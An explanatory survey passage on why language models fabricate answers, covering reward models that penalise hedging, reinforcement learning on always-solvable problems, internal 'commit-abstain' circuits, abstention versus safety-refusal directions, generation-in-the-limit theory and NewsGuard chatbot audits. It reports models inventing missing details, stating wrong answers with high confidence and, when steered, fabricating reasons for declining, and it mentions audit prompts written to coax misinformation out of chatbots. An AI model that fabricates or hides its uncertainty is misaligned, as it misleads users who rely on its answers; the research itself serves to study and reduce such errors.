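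### A preference for unhedged answers

People can't rate every answer a model generates during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore often train a reward model, which predicts how much a rater would like an answer, and use its scores as the reward. If the reward model gives low scores to expressions of doubt, the model being trained will learn to avoid them.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with versions that contained emphatic or hedging phrases. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones only 0.82. In datasets of human preferences, raters also chose plain answers slightly more often than emphatic ones. Both the raters and the reward model were biased against hedges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) looked at numerical confidence scores instead, and found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to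 answers with high stated confidence.

A dislike of hedging is enough to encourage fabrication, because fabricated answers are usually stated as plainly as true ones. A reward model could counteract this by giving an invented date a low score, but it would have to recognise the date as false. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also default to certain scores for unfamiliar answers. If the unfamiliar examples in their training were all correct, they tend to score unfamiliar answers as correct.

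Raters may have good reason to dislike hedges on correct answers, since such hedges are a nuisance. This dislike does harm only if it extends to hedges on doubtful answers.

Post-trained models are more confident in their errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five open base models and their post-trained versions. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Mistral-7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366.

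Correct answers with high confidence also became more common, but less steeply. In Mistral-7B, about 4% of the answers above 95% confidence were wrong before post-training, and about 25% afterwards. A system that answers only above that threshold would therefore give far more wrong answers after post-training. The chat format explains part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues removed it in three of the models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

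Some of the overconfidence seems to come from the training algorithm rather than from raters. Token probabilities don't measure how confident the wording is, since a model can put a high probability on "I'm not sure". Huang and colleagues also argue that the standard preference-optimisation method keeps widening the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers, whatever the raters' reasons for preferring them. When they limited that gap in Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

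### Reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer

Developers often use reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, because a program can check the answers. Nearly all of these problems have a solution, so the model gets little practice at noticing when one doesn't. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on four small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

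The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary condition. In one problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the problem gives the average of the rest. Finding the erased number requires knowing that the list starts at 1, which the altered version omits. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

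Every prompt in the dataset told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After ordinary training, the four models rarely did so. On three sets of unanswerable questions, they abstained at most 9% of the time in eleven of the twelve cases, and 16% of the time in the other.

The "tax" is large in relative terms, with abstention falling by more than 80% in some cases, but the models' average abstention rates were only between 0% and about 20% before training. One of the larger falls was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 30% to 8% on a set of unanswerable word problems.

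Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B then abstained on 81% of the word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

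The training also carried over to factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of these. But all of the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have done just as well.

This explanation overlaps with the one about grading. In ordinary training on solvable problems, "I don't know" never earns a reward. Adding unanswerable problems changed that, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the problems from that of the reward. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the reward matters more, because their models learned to abstain once an abstention earned more than an error, even though every training question had an answer.

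The choice of problems can still matter, because Gao and colleagues' method has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. If every attempt is a wrong answer or an abstention, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. If one attempt is right, training makes that answer more likely and the abstentions less likely. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from questions the model can sometimes answer, and presumably spreads to questions it can't.

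### Predictions that separate the explanations

Each explanation implies that a different change to training should help:

| Proposed cause | Change that should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | More credit for an abstention than for an error, on the same questions | Abstention rose in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and Kang and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning | "I don't know" as the example answer to unfamiliar questions only | Abstention on unfamiliar questions rose (Kang and colleagues) and wrong answers fell (Gekhman and colleagues) |
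| Raters' dislike of hedges | Preference labels that favour a hedge when the answer is doubtful, with the same algorithm | No direct test in the studies above |
| Only answerable problems | Unanswerable problems, with no change in how the reward treats abstention | No separate test, since Shi and colleagues also began to reward abstention |

The relabelling results are weaker evidence about what causes fabrication than they look, because teaching a model when to say "I don't know" might reduce guessing whatever its cause. Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment is more convincing, because it changed only the answers to unfamiliar training questions, and the model's guesses changed to match.

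*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested the open model Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. It found that abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then got worse after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. This fits the grading explanation better, because abstention should have fallen during preference optimisation if the dislike of hedges were the main reason that models don't abstain.

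Preference optimisation seems to make models more confident. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared training stages in four families of open models, including Tülu 3. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, rose by 0.093 between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. A model can apparently become more overconfident and more likely to abstain in the same stage. These comparisons alone can't identify the cause, because each stage changes both the data and the training method.

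## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing?

A model that invents a stranger's birthday doesn't have that information, so in one sense the fabrication is a failure of knowledge. But the model could still have abstained. If its internal state contains some sign that the answer is missing and it answers anyway, the failure is also one of control. Developers could fix a failure of control without teaching the model new facts.

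### A default of not answering

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, the model declined to answer because a "can't answer" circuit is active by default. When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, it answered because features for "known entities" became active and suppressed that circuit.

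To check that the "known answer" features cause this behaviour, the researchers artificially switched them on while asking Claude about Batkin. Claude then claimed, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference when the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. For example, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. When asked about a more obscure researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. The mechanism seems to treat familiarity with a name as a sign that the model has the requested fact. If so, fabrication is most likely on subjects that appear in the training text often enough for the model to recognise them, but not often enough for it to recall the requested detail.

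This evidence comes from a handful of prompts. Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. In one test, switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The mechanism probably has parts the researchers did not find.

A similar result from other models makes the basic account more credible. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to break each model's internal activity into many simpler parts, called features, and searched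 for features that were active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown ones.

The best features worked for all four types of entity. The one for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before post-training, but they also affected the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

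Pretraining already gives a model some measure of familiarity, and post-training seems to connect it to the response "I don't know". Part of the effect works through attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another. Some of these heads normally retrieve facts about a name, and they attend less to the name when the "unknown" feature is strong.

The model's own reports were less reliable than this internal measure. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for entities it didn't know.

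Outside researchers can study the internals of a model only if its weights are public, so most of the evidence about individual components comes from small open models, typically with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may work differently.

### Measuring the lean towards an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the moment just before a model produces the first token of its reply. At that point the model has computed a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. They picked out 17 tokens that typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted all the others as answering tokens. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is then

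Δ(x) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

The model leans towards answering when the margin is positive and towards abstaining when it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so the top answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the top abstaining token.

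The sign of the margin agreed with the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases, even though the margin depends on a single token and "I" can begin an answer such as "I think it was Paris" as well as an abstention. Most of the exceptions were replies that began like an answer but did not go on to give one.

Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin for ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In the first, the unanswerable questions had no known answer; in the second, they came with a passage that didn't contain the answer; and in the third, they needed several documents, one of which was missing.

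They measured how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The mean AUROC across the 30 combinations of model and dataset was 0.811, and values ranged from 0.640 to 0.913.

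The margin still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment". The models made the opposite error about as often, leaning towards abstention on roughly 30% of the answerable questions. Simply making them more cautious would therefore have reduced the first error but increased the second.

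### Which components matter

A language model of this type is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits from the final total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

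Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the K heads and MLPs, and κ is the combined contribution of the input itself and fixed biases. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each candidate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's weights alone and trained only the gates:

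1. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, they continued training while pushing every gate towards 1 (fully open).
3. From the same starting point, they separately continued training while pushing every gate towards 0 (fully closed).

A component is "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays below 0.5 despite the push to open it, and "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays above 0.5 despite the push to close it. If the gate opens when pushed open and closes when pushed closed, the component matters little for this decision.

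The components that resisted make up the commit-abstain circuit, which ranged from 2.0% of all heads and MLPs in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B, with a median of 5.2%. These shares are small partly because the researchers gated only the components that ranked highest on a simpler measure.

The method labels a component abstention-promoting if it adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and commitment-promoting if it does the reverse. The labels therefore don't show whether a component pushes towards answering or abstaining. In the paper's example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes towards an answer, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps to separate the two kinds of question. A component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts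 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although its only effect is to encourage abstention where it is correct.

This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components led to fewer abstentions. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what would be expected if these components simply pushed towards answers. Removing the abstention-promoting components also mostly turned abstentions into answers (17.1% against 7.8%). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment-promoting components maintain the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components.

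The effects of strengthening the components fit the labels better. With the commitment-promoting group at up to three times its normal strength, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models leaned towards an answer rose from 29.6% to 41.8%. Strengthening the abstention-promoting group lowered that share to 19.7% but raised wrong abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

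The timing of the contributions is more informative. Even on questions where the model ends up abstaining, they build up in favour of answering through about the first 80% of its depth, then swing sharply towards abstention. On unanswerable questions that the model answers, they keep building up in favour of answering until about 90% of the depth, and the late correction is too small to outweigh them.

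This is roughly the opposite of Anthropic's account, in which the model declines by default and familiarity overrides that default. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Claude has had its own training against fabrication, and Anthropic's questions were about unfamiliar names, while most of the questions here had no answer that anyone could determine. It is too early to say that either mechanism is how language models in general decide whether to answer.

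### How much of the signal goes unused

Nguyen and colleagues describe unsupported commitment as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, but the AUROC alone doesn't establish this. It shows that the models' internal states carry information about answerability on average. That information could still have been missing for exactly the 27% of unanswerable questions that had a positive margin.

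As a better test of whether the model's internal state contains enough information to make the right decision, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict answerability from the separate contributions of the circuit's components, before the model adds them together. On questions held back from training, the network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The network removed about two-fifths of the wrong decisions using only information already inside the model.

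The same kind of network trained on as many components from outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time, so the choice of components clearly mattered. A simple logistic regression on the circuit's components gained 10.6 points, most of the improvement.

Some of the improvement may come from learning what unanswerable questions look like in these particular datasets. On two datasets outside the policy's training data, the average gain was 6.9 points, although one left little room for improvement because the margin was already right nearly 90% of the time. For two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, the gain on these datasets was 6.3 points. A developer could use such a signal to set a confidence threshold.

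The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as an invented birthday or citation. Ferrando and colleagues have some evidence on such errors from the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B. For questions about films, cities and songs that the model did not decline, the strength of one feature just before the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. The model's internal activity apparently also reflects gaps in its own knowledge, but far from perfectly.

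Reasoning models can fail to abstain on impossible questions, even though writing out long working before they answer should give them a better chance of catching one. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, unsolvable problems from the mathematics dataset introduced in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked necessary information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems.

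The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing detail and calculated an answer from it. Others kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. One problem used the symbol ⊗ for an operation it never defined. A model wrote in its reasoning that the problem might not give enough information, then kept guessing at the operation's properties.

Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems. The probe became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. This accuracy is also an average over all problems, so it has the same weakness as the AUROC.

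In their other test, they examined the failures directly by interrupting the reasoning at various points and making the models answer at once. In more than half of the cases where the models would have gone on until the token limit, they could then correctly abstain. They could also do so in a smaller but notable share of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. The models could usually explain what was wrong with the problem too, but this is weaker evidence, because the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

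"Err knowingly" is too strong. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning, the models gave "I don't know" with less confidence in the failed cases than in the successful ones, so the internal signal was probably weaker there as well as unused. It was still strong enough to be useful. When the researchers monitored it during the reasoning and stepped in to encourage abstention, the models abstained on 61% to 78% of the unsolvable problems, and accuracy on the solvable ones fell by at most 2.5 points.

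### Abstention and safety refusal

Abstentions and safety refusals often use the same words. To find out whether the same internal process produces both, researchers usually compare directions in activation space. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-4B the list has 2,560 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of changes to the numbers, and some directions correspond to a recognisable change in the text the model is processing or in how it responds.

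Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed one such direction from pairs of questions that differ in a single phrase. For example, one question asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and its partner asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. The direction is the difference between two averages:

r = (average activations on questions that call for abstention) − (average activations on their answerable partners)

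Adding this direction to the activations in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often, including on questions it would otherwise have answered. The direction therefore influences abstention and isn't just correlated with it.

They also computed a direction for ambiguous questions and one for harmful requests, and compared all three by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harmful requests, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. These values are low, but two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Real activations are not spread evenly over the space, so this comparison makes the overlap look somewhat more surprising than it is.

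Two other studies found more overlap. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. These were only moderately similar (0.24 to 0.57), so the researchers extracted the component they shared. Adding it made models abstain on 88% to 93% of questions from a trivia set not used to compute it. The researchers then compared this shared direction with one for safety refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each.

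| Study | Models | Reason for abstaining | Similarity to safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Fictional subject | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three models, 8–12 billion parameters | Missing evidence, unsolvable problem or false premise | 0.25–0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Six models, 7–9 billion parameters | Fictional or unsupported subject | 0.70–0.79 |

The choice of prompts and layers probably explains part of the difference. Son and colleagues report the similarity at the layer where it is highest. Their prompts for the two kinds of refusal also cover the same sensitive topics, such as finding somebody's phone number, and differ in whether the person is fictional or real. A model might decline the fictional version partly for safety reasons, which would increase the similarity.

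The overlap is also lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the safety refusals from their answerable versions, and it also separated the knowledge-based refusals from their answerable versions with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge-based refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety ones, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that a process common to both kinds of refusal first leads the model to decline, and only the last layers specify the reason. In those layers, the shared direction favours words like "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy.

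Lim and colleagues found the same difference in wording. When they added the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of the valid replies cited a lack of information or a faulty premise. When they added the safety direction to the same questions, 96% to 100% cited safety.

Some of these forced abstentions contained false claims. With the abstention direction added, the models were asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra). Llama 3.1 answered that there was no record of any such person, and Gemma 3 answered that neither man had children. Pushing a model towards abstention can therefore make it fabricate a reason for not answering.

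Abstention and safety refusal are distinct, but Lim and colleagues found that weakening one can weaken the other. Developers who change how often a model abstains should therefore recheck its safety.

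## Does the absence of limits on output cause fabrication?

A popular explanation of fabrication is that nothing limits what a model may produce. The software company Definable writes on its blog that "AI models often hallucinate because they lack constraints that limit possible outcomes." In IT Pro's *AI hallucinations*, Douglas Dick, head of emerging technology risk at the accountancy firm KPMG UK, blames poor data, a lack of guardrails, or both. Google Cloud's *What are AI hallucinations?* advises developers to "limit possible outcomes" and to give the model a template.

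"Guardrails" and "constraints" can mean several things, so the claim has at least four readings:

- Nothing restricts the set of possible outputs.
- The model has no option to decline.
- No subject is off limits.
- No rules forbid harmful or disallowed content.

### Restricting the set of possible outputs

Google Cloud's advice would not really limit what a model can output. Regularisation, the technique it recommends, penalises extreme predictions during training but leaves every text possible. Its suggested template (title, introduction, body, conclusion) restricts a text's form but not its facts. Chrystal China (2023), in *What are AI hallucinations?*, an IBM guide with the same title as Google Cloud's, notes that the fake precedents ChatGPT gave a US lawyer had case names, docket numbers and quotations in the usual format. A template for legal citations would not have excluded them.

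Restricting a model's outputs would prevent fabrication. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model" and therefore never hallucinates. It is harder to learn a restriction that excludes false statements but allows most true ones.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models a version of this problem as a game. A "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, which can stand for all true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the generator also has, then reveals that language's strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator has to output a string that the opponent hasn't revealed. The generator "generates in the limit" if, from some point on, all its outputs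 belong to the secret language.

Suppose the list contains only two languages, the positive multiples of 4 and the positive even numbers, and the opponent reveals 4, 8 and 12. A generator can safely output 16 and then 20 without working out which language is the target, because both numbers belong to both languages. But if it keeps to multiples of 4 and the target is the even numbers, it misses 6, 10, 14 and so on. Outputting 6 would cover more of the even numbers, but it would be an error if the target is the multiples of 4.

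With only two candidates, the generator can eventually avoid errors and cover everything. It can keep to the multiples of 4 until the opponent reveals a number such as 6, then switch to all even numbers. If the target is the even numbers, the opponent must reveal such a number at some point.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm generates in the limit for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered, even if it is infinite. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the secret language from examples is impossible for most infinite lists. But the algorithm works by limiting itself to an ever smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of breadth was necessary. Charikar and Pabbaraju were among those who took up the question, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in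 the Limit* (2024).

A list with infinitely many languages shows why breadth is difficult. For every whole number, positive or negative, it contains the language made up of that number and everything above it. It also contains one language made up of all whole numbers. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, use this list to show how easy it is to stay valid: the generator just outputs a number larger than any it has seen. To test breadth, let the generator output a whole set of numbers at each step, and require it to end up with exactly those target numbers that the opponent hasn't revealed. The opponent can then defeat it as follows:

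1. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator settles on "everything from 0 up". The generator has to do this eventually, because that may be the target.
2. The opponent reveals −1 and continues upwards until the generator settles on "everything from −1 up".
3. The opponent reveals −2, and continues in the same way without end.

Every whole number eventually appears, so the target is the language of all whole numbers, but the generator keeps returning to sets that omit infinitely many of them. If it instead switches permanently to all whole numbers, it makes errors whenever the target has a starting point.

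Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator can achieve full breadth without errors only for lists on which a learner could identify the target, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be very hard. Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings doesn't help much. It still can't succeed on the regular languages, which are simple patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognise, and human languages are far more complex.

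In their earlier paper, however, Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and breadth are both possible for every countable list of languages if the training data also include strings from outside the target language, labeled as invalid. In the game above, learning that −1 is invalid would rule out every language that starts below 0. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could give language models this kind of information.

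All of these results require the errors to stop at some point. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow them to continue at a limited rate:

limsup |Wₜ|/t ≤ β as t → ∞

Wₜ is the set of steps up to t at which the generator's output is incorrect, so at most a share β of its outputs may be wrong in the long run. An error rate of zero still allows infinitely many errors. For example, a generator that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 10 errors in its first 100 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so its error rate approaches zero.

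Allowing errors lets algorithms handle more lists. Some lists that no algorithm can handle with a finite number of errors can be handled with infinitely many errors at a rate of zero. For every rate above zero, some list requires at least that rate. But allowing errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues construct lists on which the generator can cover only a certain fraction of the target, however often it is allowed to be wrong.

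These new separations all involve uncountable lists, which makes them less relevant to software. Any list of languages that computer programs can define is countable, because one can number the programs. For countable lists, an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei stops making errors after a finite time and still covers at least half of the target. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because it may miss infinitely many strings, while those results concern generators that miss at most finitely many.

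The popular claim is partly right about the set of outputs. A tighter limit would prevent fabrication, but true examples alone usually don't show where to set it without also excluding many true statements. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by simply changing a setting. The theory is also far removed from chatbots. It assumes the generator has unlimited time, includes no equivalent of "I don't know", and doesn't predict how often a real model will fabricate.

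A developer can still choose a narrow limit for a particular product. In Freethink's *Can we stop AI hallucinations?*, Kjell Carlsson of the software company Domino Data Lab recommends constraining models in applications that must be reliable and removing the constraints when people want creative ideas. For legal research, software could block any citation that doesn't match an entry in a database of real cases. That would stop invented cases, but not false descriptions of real ones.

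### The option to decline

Marwala's essay for United Nations University describes a different missing limit, arguing that the system always answers by design and "lacks an inherent mechanism" for admitting ignorance. This claim is too strong for language models, which can output "I don't know" like any other response. Claude 3.5 Haiku even seems to decline by default when it doesn't recognise a name. The claim is closer to the truth for image generators, which produce a picture for any prompt unless separate software blocks the request.

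A more accurate claim is that models fabricate more when they are less likely to decline to answer. The clearest evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-5-mini gave far more wrong answers, and only slightly more right ones, when it was told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

Audits of commercial chatbots seem to show the same effect on a larger scale. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, compares ten chatbots' responses in August 2024 with those in August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff".

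NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains that each audit uses ten false claims spreading online. Auditors turn each claim into three prompts, so each chatbot gets 30. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a "malign actor" prompt is meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The auditors rate each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. According to IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*, a non-response is a generic statement that fails to recognise and refute the claim, so the category is broader than abstention.

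Part of the rise comes from the chatbots answering more prompts. In August 2024, they gave a substantive answer to 69 of every 100 prompts and repeated a falsehood in 18 of those answers, or 26%. A year later, they answered all 100 and repeated a falsehood in 35. If they had answered the other 31 prompts in 2024 with the same 26% error rate, they would have repeated about 8 more falsehoods. On that assumption, answering every prompt explains about half of the 17-point rise from 18% to 35% of all prompts.

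The assumption may be wrong, because chatbots might have avoided the harder questions. If 17 of the 31 unanswered prompts would have led to falsehoods, non-responses could explain the entire average rise. But the results for individual chatbots count against this. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. Perplexity had no non-responses in 2024, so a drop in non-responses can't explain its increase. As one of ten chatbots, it accounts for 4.7 points of the average rise, more than a quarter of the total.

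The choice of months also matters a lot. The table adds the first audit, from July 2024, using figures from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. It also adds two audits from 2025, described in *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025). The last column excludes non-responses.

| Audit | Falsehoods | Non-responses | Debunks | Falsehoods among answers |
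|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

From July 2024 to July 2025, non-responses fell by 24 percentage points and falsehoods fell from 30% to 20%. Falsehoods then rose by 15 points in a single month, nearly as much as in the year that NewsGuard highlights, although non-responses fell by only 5. Each audit uses ten new claims, so the result probably depends heavily on which claims are circulating, and the headline comparison is weak evidence for any long-term trend.

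NewsGuard (2025) reports in its press release that its "fail rate", which counts both falsehoods and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35% over the year. Whether this is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

Web search complicates the comparison further. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers made chatbots respond to more prompts and gave them web access in the same year. Search makes it reasonable for a chatbot to stop citing its training cutoff, but it also supplies false articles for the chatbot to repeat. The audits can't separate the effects of the two changes. New access to search doesn't explain Perplexity's decline, though, because Perplexity has searched the web since its launch.

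These falsehoods also differ from an invented birthday because they were already online. The most widely repeated claim in June 2025 was that flight data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly into Iran. British and Australian news outlets had published it, and six of eleven chatbots confirmed it when Talbot and Olson asked. The chatbots had sources for their answer, but the sources were wrong. Either declining to answer or using better sources would have prevented the error, but better sources would not stop a model from making up a date.

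The 2026 results are somewhat better. The January audit in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven chatbots repeated just over 28% of false claims. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. This test had no malign prompts, so it was easier than the regular audits. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, still got misinformation from several models in August, even about claims it had already written about.

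In one question, NPR asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six corrected the premise. A system that has the evidence to debunk a claim can answer more questions without repeating more falsehoods, so the option to decline matters most when that evidence is missing.

### Formats that require an answer

Some limits on output can cause fabrication. Developers often need a model's answer in a fixed format, such as a form with a field for a date. One way to enforce this is for software to block every token that would break the format. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled so that they add up to one. In simplified form, for a whole answer a:

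p′(a) = p(a) / P(permitted answers)

Here p is the model's original probability for the answer, and P is its total original probability for all permitted answers. Blocked answers get a probability of zero.

Suppose a model asked for a stranger's birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over 365 dates. With no limit on its output, it names a wrong date about 10% of the time. If the output format allows only dates, each date becomes ten times as probable, and the model names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time. The tighter limit increases fabrication even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

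The example uses invented numbers and follows from the arithmetic of blocking tokens, not from an experiment with real forms. In practice, how much harm a required field does depends on how often the information is missing. Letting the field contain "unknown" helps only if the model uses that option, and the models in Shi and colleagues' experiments rarely used a similar one after ordinary reinforcement learning.

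A prompt can create the same pressure without blocking any tokens. China's IBM guide recommends structured prompts, and her example asks for three key risks from a policy document and tells the model not to infer any that the document doesn't mention. If the document mentions only two, the model has to break one of these instructions, either by listing only two, which is honest but incomplete, or by inventing a third.

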